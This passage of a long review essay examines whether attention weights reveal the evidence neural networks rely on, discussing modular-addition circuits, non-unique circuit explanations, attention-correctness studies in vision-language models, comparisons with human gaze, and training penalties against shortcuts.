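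Zhong and colleagues confirmed the difference by removing everything except one circle from the number vectors of two networks, a standard transformer and one whose attention they had fixed to be constant. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on every pair of numbers separated by certain distances, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the standard transformer, which used the Clock algorithm, still got 100%. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's single-circle scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

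Attention helped determine which algorithm a network learned. The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can perform. As the researchers gradually increased the share of attention that the network could adjust, the learned algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. The researchers identified the algorithm from the pattern of scores and a gradient test, not from a heat map. The gradient test checks whether a small change to either input affects the output in the same way. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

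There are only 3,481 possible questions (59 × 59), and both networks answer them all correctly. The difference between the networks would therefore matter only if someone damaged or modified them, as the researchers did.

Clock and Pizza may not be different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, two remainders can be enough to identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining the groups identifies the right one.

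McCracken and colleagues found this structure in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. Whether two models compute an answer differently may therefore depend on how detailed the description is, so it is more useful to ask whether a difference has consequences, and for these networks it has none in normal use.

### When training settles on one pattern

Many sets of attention weights can give the same output, but training may still favour one of them. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12. These formed three groups of four, and the nearest group had the most influence. Several ways of dividing the influence among the positions would have given the same predictions, but small transformers with three heads consistently learned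 to use one head for each group.

They learned this in stages. In one run, all three heads were attending mainly to the nearest four tokens by step 60. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. To check what the model was using, Yüksel and colleagues trained other models that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. The attention patterns had therefore correctly shown which tokens mattered at each stage, and the restricted models provided independent evidence of this.

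When the groups overlapped, more than one simple pattern could solve the task, and the random initialization could affect which one the model learned. Even without overlap, the result probably depends on the design. The relevant tokens were always at the same distances, and information about all but the most recent one could reach the prediction only through a single layer of attention. In the bracket models, the values could cancel matched pairs under many sets of weights. Attention patterns may be easier to trust when the evidence has no other route to the prediction, but large language models have many layers and many routes.

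### Heads behind everyday reasoning

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, applied interventions to much larger models. They asked whether language models answer everyday questions by using general rules or by responding to the particular things mentioned. In one prompt, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, since it isn't on the stove, but people and models often say it gets warmer.

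On 433 such prompts, 142 people got 71% right on average. Gemma-4-12b, the open model whose answers best matched people's, got 61%. Its results across kinds of prompt correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 got 90%, but its results resembled people's less.

The researchers wrote six variants of each prompt to find the heads responsible. Three made a change that should alter the answer, such as replacing "North" with "South", and three made one that should not, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain". This directly tests a model's reasons, because a model that answers for the right reasons should respond to changes in the evidence and ignore irrelevant changes.

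They then estimated how much patching each head's output from a variant into the original prompt would change the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. They called a head content-sensitive if it responded more to the irrelevant details, and abstraction-sensitive if it responded more to the relevant relations. To save computation, they counted only what each head adds directly to the final scores. This leaves out any effect a head has through later layers, although the estimates agreed closely with those from actual ablations.

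The outputs of the content-sensitive heads helped predict how many people would get a prompt right, including on prompts the researchers had held back. They were better predictors than the outputs of the abstraction-sensitive heads, but the advantage was modest once the researchers controlled for prompt type and how common the wording was. The content-sensitive heads then explained at most about 5 percentage points more of the variation in people's accuracy.

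Ablation supported the same conclusion. Setting even a few content-sensitive heads to zero made the model's answers less like people's, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. These results held across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because they match patterns, and that people probably do much the same.

Another possible explanation for the ablation result is general damage to the model. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where removing a head can disturb everything that follows. The random heads came from anywhere else in the model, so they don't control for this. Removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the model's accuracy more than removing random heads did, which suggests that general damage caused some of the lost resemblance. Comparing content-sensitive heads with random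 heads from the same layers would help test this.

A follow-up experiment that changed only an irrelevant detail gives clearer evidence about reasons. When coffee was on the table, people correctly answered 79% of the time that it would get colder, but when stew replaced the coffee, they did so less than 1% of the time. Gemma-4-12b was even more sensitive to such details, though its results correlated only moderately with people's (0.40). A correct answer about coffee is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model has taken account of where the coffee is. Changing the noun shows this without access to the model's internals, and the work on heads suggests where in the model the sensitivity may arise. That work used the heads' outputs, not their attention weights, so it doesn't show that anyone could have found the same heads from a heat map.

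### More than one circuit

Critics can also use the argument from non-uniqueness against this view. If many sets of attention weights are compatible with one answer, many circuits may be too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit in it.

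They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different procedures for computing XOR. When they used interventions to check whether the network followed either procedure, it matched both perfectly.

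Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Some of these explanations may be near-copies, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts separately. But near-copies can't explain why two different procedures both fitted perfectly.

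Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs but not the task led to circuits with different parts in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits did the same job and were interchangeable, so circuits with different parts may still share a mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits changed with reasonable choices of analysis and were not interchangeable.

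*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* studied models from three families. It took groups of neurons that a typical demonstration would report as responsible for an answer and tested every subset of each group. More than one subset could be sufficient for the answer, and this was more common when the model was unsure. This is awkward for auditors, who may most want explanations of uncertain answers.

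Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model, in which case having several good explanations may not matter. Another is to require a circuit to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, because an isolated circuit can give the right answers even if the full network relies on something else. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different tests. Choosing the simplest circuit is not enough, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments.

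Many questions about safety can be answered without identifying a unique circuit. Removing the hospital tag from an X-ray can reveal that a diagnosis depends on it, whichever circuit is responsible. The balance condition also avoids the problem, because it applies to every model of the kind Wen and colleagues analysed, however many circuits each contains. Non-uniqueness is a serious objection to the claim that a model works in one particular way, but a weaker objection to the claim that it will fail if it lacks a certain property. Finding the balance condition took a mathematical analysis of a very small network and a task with exact rules, which everyday questions about soup and stoves don't have.

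## Whether attending to the right evidence goes with right answers

The four views disagree about what attention can show, but part of the dispute can be tested. Researchers can mark the evidence for each question, measure how much attention a model gives it, and check whether the answer is right. If attention to the evidence is a sign of good reasons, right answers should at least be more common when the model attends to it than when it doesn't.

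### Four cases

Every answer belongs to one of four cases. Each has an obvious interpretation, but could also come about in another way.

| Answer | Attention | Obvious interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | On the evidence | The model used the evidence | The model already knew the answer, or used a shortcut inside the marked region |
| Wrong | On the evidence | The model found the evidence but misread it or failed to use it | The attention had little effect on the output |
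| Right | Off the evidence | The model used a shortcut, prior knowledge or a guess | The input contained other good evidence, or the model gathered the evidence in another layer |
| Wrong | Off the evidence | The model missed the evidence | The model would have misread the evidence anyway |

Correct answers with attention on the evidence are easy to find, and *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows several, but they don't prove that the model used the evidence to answer. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 vision-language models gave the correct number of parts of familiar things in 91.6% of ordinary pictures, but in only 49.5% of pictures altered to show an unusual number. Most of the errors gave the usual number. A model may therefore attend to a dog's legs and correctly say there are four without having counted them.

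Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, describe a model that answered wrongly with its attention in the right place. A photograph shows a dog on a surfboard, wearing a red collar. PaliGemma, a small Google model, answered that the dog had no collar, although its attention was focused tightly on a single area, the dog. In another example, a model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair.

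*MM-OPD* (Tong, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model answered wrongly even though its reasoning contained the right evidence. The model had correctly written out the relevant values from an image, but it then attended more to a misleading statement elsewhere in its reasoning and based its answer on that.

It is harder to find a clear example of a model answering correctly without attending to the evidence. Mann and colleagues report scattered attention in 22% of correct answers, often to questions such as whether a picture shows a rainy day. But the evidence for rain may be spread over the whole picture, so scattered attention is not necessarily misplaced. The digit classifier that relied on coloured squares is a better example, though the evidence of that reliance came from saliency maps, not attention weights.

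### Three ways to compare

Three studies of vision-language models seem to give conflicting accounts of how often these cases occur. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. For each layer of a model, they compared the attention on image patches inside and outside the boxes. In the later layers, the patches inside received much more, even when the answer was wrong.

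Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models could make better use of the evidence they attended to. Using 100 examples, they chose the 10% of each model's layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For each new question, they darkened the parts of the image that received little attention in those layers and asked the question again. Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points, with gains from 3.6 to 11.1.

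The experiment supports their explanation less firmly than the average gain suggests. Reading the attention of the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention map for those four. One of the four had the gain of 11.1 points, which therefore doesn't show that this model had found the evidence itself. The other four models gained 5.5 points on average, nearly as much as the average for all eight. But the second prompt also told every model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region, and that instruction alone could raise scores when only an exact match counts. A prompt that only told the models to focus on the relevant evidence changed scores by less than a point, but it didn't limit them to words from the picture.

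In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) compared attention between questions instead of between parts of an image. Their benchmark consists of visual puzzles with four or six possible answers, such as working out how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened. For 200 puzzles, they measured the share of the final layer's attention that fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. This share correlated with getting the puzzle right at 0.34. The correlation rose to 0.41 after they corrected for attention that collects on uninformative parts of the background.

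When an answer was right, the correct option received 0.24 of the attention on average and the wrong options 0.16. When an answer was wrong, the chosen option and the correct one received about the same attention (0.18 and 0.17), which suggests that a model does not simply attend to whichever option it is about to choose.

Sinha and colleagues report that even in the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option, accuracy was only 35.7%, against about 80% for people. This figure is hard to reconcile with their others. They count 87 right answers among the 200, or 43.5%, and a positive correlation should put the top quarter above that. If the attention scores roughly follow a bell curve, the reported averages and spreads imply that over 70% of the top quarter were right. The 43.5% is also surprisingly high, because the best model in the study averaged only 33% across the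 eight kinds of puzzle. At least one of these figures probably comes from a different sample or is a mistake.

Attention to the correct option is also an imperfect measure of attention to the evidence. To solve a folding puzzle, a model has to look at the folded sheet and compare the options, so attention to the correct option partly reflects whether the model has already recognised the answer.

Mann and colleagues asked whether tightly focused attention is a sign that an answer is reliable. They gave three small models a total of 3,090 test questions, mostly about which objects a picture contained, how many there were and where they were. One measure of focus was the number of separate clusters in the attention map. The other was entropy,

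H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of attention on patch i. Entropy is 0 when one patch receives all the attention and rises as the attention spreads out. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for clusters and −0.012 for entropy, and the sample was large enough to make a true correlation beyond about 0.05 in either direction unlikely.

Neither measure depends on where the attention falls. The entropy is 0 whether a model puts all its attention on the dog's collar or all of it on the sea. The study therefore counts against the idea that a sharp map means a trustworthy answer, but it doesn't test whether attention on the evidence goes with right answers.

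The three results can all be true of the same model. Suppose a patch of evidence receives three times as much attention as other patches when the answer is wrong and four times as much when it is right. Liu and colleagues' comparison would show that the model attends to the evidence even when it answers wrongly. A comparison between questions, like that of Sinha and colleagues, would show a positive correlation. The overall spread of attention could still be the same for right and wrong answers if attention on the other patches was more concentrated when the answer was wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a pattern like this in models that read text from images. Attention on the evidence was high for both right and wrong answers but slightly lower for wrong ones, most visibly in the GLM family.

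Even Mann and colleagues found some sign of a link between attention and correctness. When they used only the heads that contributed most to the output, attention explained up to 8% of the variation in PaliGemma's correctness, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. The equivalent correlation was below 0.1 for the other two models. They also trained a small network to predict from LLaVA's attention maps in all 32 layers whether an answer was right. It ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness that the measures of focus miss. However, checking how often ten sampled answers agreed, without using attention, did better, at 78.4%.

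The size of the difference in attention between right and wrong answers depends heavily on how attention is measured. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) counts strong attention links between patches of the same image. On questions about whether an object was present, 13.1% of these links involved the relevant region when the answer was right, compared with 4.2% when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues instead measured attention from the text to the image, so their models could attend to the evidence at that stage even if the image patches had exchanged little information about it.

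In text, more attention to the words a question is about can even go with wrong answers. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten language models on prompts in which a user states a false belief and then asks whether they hold it. In all ten models, attention to the false claim was higher when the answer was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. This makes sense if the models that failed were assessing whether the claim was true, when the right answer depended only on the user having stated it. Someone who labeled the claim as the evidence would conclude that attending to evidence makes answers worse, but the words "I believe" are probably better evidence.

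### Needed for an answer, or a sign that it is right

Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, even though the focus of attention had almost no correlation with correctness. Both results can hold because something needed for right answers may be just as common among wrong ones, in which case it doesn't predict which answers are right.

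The drop may overstate how much the models needed those particular patches, since hiding any large part of a picture can hurt performance. Mann and colleagues report no comparison with hiding other patches. In a similar experiment by Hu and colleagues, hiding an irrelevant region the same size as the evidence lowered the score by 5.6 points.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that attention on the correct option is "necessary but not sufficient" for correct reasoning. The dog's collar example shows that it isn't sufficient, because the model answered wrong with its attention in the right place. If it were necessary, the model would never answer correctly without it, and a correlation can't show that. Suppose a model gets 67 of 100 questions right when it attends to the evidence, and 33 of another 100 right when it doesn't. The correlation between attending to the evidence and answering correctly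 is exactly 0.34, but a third of the right answers came without attention on the evidence.

Information can move between positions in these models only through attention, so the picture can't affect the answer without it. But the attention weight on the evidence doesn't have to be large, because the size of the value vector matters too. The information can also travel indirectly, through other positions. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) reports that on questions that require a model to pick out an object, right answers depended much more than wrong ones on what the model had stored at the object's position. Yet blocking attention from the answer's position to the object made hardly any difference, so the information probably took an indirect route.

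A proper test of necessity has to block every direct route from the evidence to the text. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in LLaVA-NeXT. Many vision-language models divide an image into tiles, and changing the image's size by one pixel can change the tiling and turn a right answer into a wrong one. This let the researchers compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question about the same image. They stopped all text positions, in every layer, from attending to the region that contained the answer. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of other image positions.

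After the researchers subtracted the control's effect, blocking the evidence changed 82.1% of the right answers and only 38.5% of the wrong ones. Most of the right answers, though apparently not all, therefore required direct attention to the evidence. When the researchers instead told the model which text to read, blocking the region disrupted its reading about equally often under both tilings (71.8% and 74.4%). The model could still read the region under the tiling that caused the error, but relied on it less when answering the original question.

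This supports a link between attention and good reasons better than any of the correlations do. But the study found only 54 errors in LLaVA-NeXT where the model could still read the answer, and changing the tiling could correct every one of them. Blocking attention also shows only whether it has an effect. An auditor looking at a heat map would see only the original weights, and the blocking test doesn't show whether those were high.

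### Missing the evidence or misreading it

A model can answer wrongly because it missed the evidence or because it misread it, and the two problems need different remedies. Elbakian and Carton (2025) separated these causes in text tasks in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*. They gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a few worked examples and then 300 documents from each of five collections in which people had marked the evidence. The models had to quote their evidence and then choose a label, such as whether a paper supports a claim. The study measured what the models quoted, not what they attended to, and a model can quote a sentence without relying on it.

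For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the model had quoted most of the marked evidence and whether it chose the right label in a separate run with that evidence in the prompt. The table shows GPT-4's errors.

| Task | Errors | Missed evidence, right when supplied | Missed evidence, still wrong | Found evidence, right when supplied | Found evidence, still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
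| Reading comprehension | 41 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Scientific claims | 50 | 5 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Personal attacks | 77 | 0 | 5 | 26 | 46 |
| Health claims | 55 | 40 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Medical trials | 19 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

By Elbakian and Carton's count, GPT-4 had found the evidence in 155 of its 242 errors. When a model had found the evidence but answered correctly only after a prompt singled it out, they think other passages had misled the model. When the model still answered incorrectly, they conclude that it had misread the evidence.

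That total probably exaggerates how often GPT-4 found the evidence. A comment with no personal attack has no evidence to mark, so a model that wrongly calls it an attack may count as having found all the evidence. Consistent with this, GPT-4's wrong answers about personal attacks quoted 92% of the marked evidence on average, but only 18% of what they quoted was marked. The scientific claims task also includes documents with no relevant evidence, so it may have the same problem. On the remaining three tasks, GPT-4 missed the evidence in 70 of 115 errors. Missing the evidence and misreading it are both common, and which is more common depends on the task.

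Failing to quote the marked evidence was often harmless. On the health claims, GPT-4 quoted little of it in 150 cases. In 97 of these, it chose the right label both when the researchers supplied the evidence and when they deleted it from the document. Elbakian and Carton take this to mean that the document contained other usable evidence. GPT-4 may also have known some of the medical answers already. So a model that answers correctly without attending to the marked evidence isn't necessarily using a shortcut.

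In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in images, and trained a small classifier to detect the right answer in the model's vectors at the object's position. They estimate that the information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with cautious lower limits of 77.5% and 61.0%. A classifier may extract information that the model itself cannot use, so the researchers also tried increasing attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had detected the information as when it hadn't, so at least some of the unused information was usable.

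Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without a classifier. They collected 300 errors across four models, all caused by a change of tiling. In 59.3% of these errors, the model could copy the complete answer from the image when told what to read.

### Changing the evidence

To settle whether attention shows what an answer depends on, researchers would have to mark the evidence for every question, change it, and record the model's attention and answer. If attention does show this, the answers with the most attention on the evidence should change most often when the evidence changes. As a control, they would also change an irrelevant region of the same size. Replacing the evidence is better than hiding it because a model that uses the evidence should switch to the new right answer, whereas hiding it may only confuse the model.

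Hu and colleagues come closest to this design. They compared two versions of a Qwen vision-language model. Training rewarded both for right answers and also pushed one of them to attend to the evidence, in a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The table shows their accuracy on 1,000 new questions.

| Condition | Trained on answers only | Also trained to attend to evidence |
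|---|---|---|
| Original image | 79.0% | 82.3% |
| Evidence hidden | 19.6% | 10.9% |
| Irrelevant region of equal size hidden | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| Attention to evidence suppressed in one layer | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Equal attention elsewhere suppressed | 77.6% | 80.5% |
| No image | 12.8% | 12.5% |

Both versions depended heavily on the evidence. But suppressing attention to it in the chosen layer lowered the first version's score by only 2.8 points more than the control did, presumably because other layers still supplied the information. Reading that layer's heat map as the reason for the answer would therefore miss most of the process.

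The second version is the best result here for supporters of attention agreement. Training it to attend to the evidence made its answers depend more on the evidence. Hiding the evidence lowered its score by 65.2 points more than the control did, compared with 53.8 for the first version. The attention targets also had to be roughly in the right place. On three benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6% without attention training, 81.8% with correct targets and 76.2% with randomly placed ones. Training can therefore strengthen the link between attention and reliance, but an auditor can't tell from these results how strong the link is in a model that someone else has trained.

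Tong and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, by replacing pictures with captions or the computer code that had drawn them. In 600 examples, the model attended more to misleading evidence than to correct evidence when it saw the picture, and more to correct evidence when it read the caption or code. Accuracy was also 10.2 to 23.6 percentage points higher with the text across several models and datasets. Attention and accuracy improved together, but the text may have made the problems easier in ways unrelated to attention.

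Other work from 2026 covers parts of the design. *Evidence-RL* (2026) replaces the evidence region, and other regions of equal size, with an average of their surroundings, and rewards a model in training when its answer depends more on the evidence. *CounterCount* alters pictures so that the right answer changes. Directing the models' attention to the relevant parts moved their counts towards what the picture showed. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026) checks attention maps in four models, with 300 examples each. The maps showed where the models attended, but gave no stable rule for deciding which answers to correct.

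None of these studies reports whether the individual answers with the most attention on the evidence were the ones that changed when the evidence changed. On held-out questions, Hu and colleagues measured both attention and the effect of hiding the evidence, so they may already have the data to check this. The result would apply only to models whose weights are public, because outsiders can't read the attention of the leading commercial models.

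## Whether human attention is the right target for a model

Other researchers compare a model's attention with where people look, rather than with marked evidence regions, and some train models to match human attention. This makes sense only if people largely agree on where to look and look mainly at the evidence, and both assumptions are only partly true.

### How closely two viewers agree

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthrige and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. For each photograph, 27 of the viewers chose someone in it and said what that person was paying attention to. The other 22 described the whole scene. The researchers turned each viewer's gaze into a heat map and compared the maps of viewers who had done the same task. The average rank correlation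 between two viewers' maps was 0.272 for the first task and 0.248 for the second.

These figures are low partly because one viewer looks at only a few places, and partly by chance. Viewers may still have a good deal in common. Suppose each map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, and two viewers correlate at 0.25. The averages of two groups of n viewers should then correlate at about

0.25n / (1 + 0.25(n − 1)),

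which is 0.79 for groups of 11. One person's gaze is therefore a poor target for a model, while the average over a dozen people is fairly stable.

Christian and colleagues express a model's agreement with gaze as a percentage of the agreement between two viewers. They treat that agreement as an upper limit, but a model can exceed it. If two viewers' maps correlate at 0.25, a map of only their shared pattern would correlate with each viewer's map at √0.25, or 0.5, because it would contain no noise of its own. A score of 89% therefore means that the model predicts a viewer's gaze nearly as well as another viewer's gaze does, and it could still improve a lot.

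### Four captioning models

The researchers trained four models on the same captions, pairing each of two encoders, which process the photograph, with each of two decoders, which write the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder was either an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that computes one attention map per word, or a transformer with 32 heads. For the transformer decoders and two larger public models, the researchers scored only the head that best matched human gaze.

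The table gives agreement with gaze as a percentage of the agreement between viewers. For the last two columns, the researchers statistically removed the general tendency to look at the middle of a picture.

| Map | Someone's attention | Whole scene | Someone's attention, centre removed | Whole scene, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
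| CNN with transformer | 74% | 61% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT with transformer | 57% | 48% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| Average gaze on the other 199 photographs | 74% | 94% | – | – |
| Outlines of the people in the photograph | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

The models with LSTM decoders matched gaze better than those with transformer decoders. But when viewers described the whole scene, the average of gaze on the other photographs matched better than any of the four trained models. Correcting for centre bias narrowed most of the gaps between decoders, and one of the four comparisons was no longer statistically significant. The LSTM and transformer decoders also differed in size and depth, so the type of decoder may not be the only cause of the gaps.

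The outlines of people give a clearer reason against using gaze as a standard. When the task was to say what someone was paying attention to, they reached 98%, matching gaze almost as well as another viewer's gaze would. But if the answer is "the red truck", a map that highlights only the man looking at it omits the truck, which is half the evidence.

The models' different attention patterns would matter more if the models did the task equally well. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers compared each model's captions with people's by converting both to vectors. The average similarity was between 0.476 and 0.521 for all six models, and about 0.51 between two people's captions. The researchers conclude that the captions were of comparable quality. However, this similarity is a weak test of correctness, since a caption that names a blue truck instead of a red one would probably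 score nearly as well. The similar scores therefore don't establish that the captions were equally often right.

The same version of the paper measured how widely attention was spread over the 196 squares into which the models divided a photograph. People's gaze was as concentrated as if they had looked at only 18 to 26 squares. The figure was about 195 for the LSTM decoders and 84 to 146 for the trained models with transformer decoders. A nearly uniform map can score well on rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the weights. The researchers also averaged each map over all the words in the caption, which could hide sharper attention at individual words. This may explain why giving every square equal weight still changed the LSTM models' captions considerably.

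The LSTM models' attention also changed little between tasks. Their maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.38 for the vision transformer with a transformer decoder. The researchers conclude that the LSTM models adapted less than people do, but their data on people leave this in doubt. Two viewers doing different tasks agreed at 0.247, only slightly less than viewers doing the same task (0.284 and 0.262 in that version), so the pattern that people shared can't have changed much between tasks either.

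### Accuracy and likeness to people

Shen's suggestion that humanlike attention goes with accuracy has a well-known counterexample. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 image classifiers with three datasets on how people recognise objects. The more accurate networks were less like people in which parts of an image they relied on and how they used them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), an overview, reports that this trade-off appeared in all three datasets. In one of these, ClickMe, people marked the parts of an object that help to identify it, so the data are closer to an evidence region than to gaze.

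The trade-off may arise because photographs contain many clues that people ignore, such as the texture of a background, and networks that use them score higher on tests. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the clues still work on other images. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. When Fel and colleagues trained networks to use human strategies as well as to give the right label, both agreement with humans and accuracy improved.

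Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which recent vision transformers matched people's preference for living things less well than AlexNet, a network from 2012. In the study of captions, Qwen3.5, the newer of the two public models, matched gaze less well than Molmo, but two models can't establish a trend, and both makers had trained their models to point to places in images. In the work by Kang and colleagues, however, the strongest vision-language models made errors most like those of people who had time to search the picture. A model's errors can therefore become more like people's even while the pixels it uses become less like the ones people use.

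### Reading

Gaze during reading is easier to compare with attention weights, because both give a number for each word. *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* (Mouratidi and Poesio, 2025) used recordings of 12 people who read 300 sentences normally and 407 while looking for a particular relation between the things mentioned. It compared the readers' average gaze with attention in BERT and in Llama 3.1-8B, a much larger and more recent model.

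In normal reading, gaze correlated most strongly with attention in BERT's first layer (0.69) and Llama's second (0.40). Attention flow treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each word through all the layers. Using it raised BERT's correlation to 0.74 but lowered Llama's to −0.11. With gradients, the correlations were 0.68 for BERT and 0.27 for Llama.

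These correlations are much higher than those for photographs partly because the researchers averaged gaze over 12 readers before comparing. Much of the match may also arise because people spend longer on long or rare words, and BERT gave such words more attention too. But word features don't fully explain the match, since adding BERT's attention to a statistical model that already included word length, frequency, type and predictability still improved its estimates of gaze.

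Several differences could explain why Llama matched gaze less well. It is more than 70 times larger than this version of BERT, and it learned by predicting the next word, whereas BERT learned to fill in missing words using the context on both sides. A word in Llama can also receive attention only from itself and later words, so early words can receive it from more places. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected for this in attention flow but not in the raw weights. Because of these differences, the result is weak evidence that more capable language models attend less like people.

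The effect of the task is more relevant here, because gaze ought to be most useful as a guide to the evidence when readers are looking for something specific. BERT's raw attention matched gaze less well when people were looking for a relation (0.56) than when they were reading normally (0.69), and the other two measures fell by similar amounts. The researchers had told both models what to look for but hadn't trained them on the task.

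Training a model on the same task as human readers may make its attention more like theirs. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), people saw a question before a passage and spent longer on the lines relevant to it. In transformers trained to answer such questions, attention in the deep layers also depended on relevance, while attention in the shallow layers depended more on features of the text. Relevance mainly affected how often readers went back to a word, and had little effect on how long they spent on it the first time. Rereading might therefore be a better indicator of the evidence for an answer than total reading time.

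### Penalising reliance outside the evidence

Training can push a model towards the evidence without using gaze at all. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed adding a penalty to the usual training objective. Someone marks each pixel i with Aᵢ = 1 if it should not affect the answer and Aᵢ = 0 otherwise. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the network's weights small, the network then minimises

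−log p(right answer) + λ Σᵢ Aᵢ (∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²,

where xᵢ is the value of the pixel, pₖ is the probability the network gives to answer k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel affects the probabilities. If it is 3 at a marked pixel in the corner and 2 at an unmarked pixel on a digit, only the first counts, and the penalty is 9λ. Reducing the derivative in the corner to 1 would cut the penalty to λ. The penalty concerns small changes, so a network could satisfy it and still respond when someone removes the whole corner.

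*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) tested this penalty on two versions of the handwritten digits. In one, grey patches near the edge of the image revealed the digit during training. In the other, each digit had its own colour during training, and the test reversed the colours. The paper compared the penalty with its own method, which trains the network to match maps of the digit produced by a vision-language model.

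| Training | Accuracy with grey patches | Accuracy with coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8% | 0.1% |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Maps from a vision-language model | 96.2% | 64.9% |

The penalty almost eliminated errors when the shortcut was outside the digit, but it did not help when the shortcut was the digit's colour. As in the red apple problem, the shortcut and the evidence occupied the same pixels. Accuracy in the colour case was far below the 10% expected from guessing because the reversed colours led the network to wrong answers almost every time.

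Yang and colleagues did better on the coloured digits partly because they used only a thin band along each digit's edge as the target, which favours shape over colour. In the other test, they told the vision-language model to treat a "corner patch" as background. Both choices depended on knowing the shortcut in advance, and the researchers did not test random maps as a control.

### When the wrong targets work too

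Earlier work on visual question answering shows why that control is important. Systems of the time often relied on common answers, for example by answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas. Researchers tested them on a dataset whose common answers differed between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, used human attention to make the systems rely more on the picture. HINT trains a system so that ranking the regions of a picture by their influence on the right answer gives the same order as ranking them by human attention. SCR penalises a system if a region that people consider important supports a wrong answer more than the right one.

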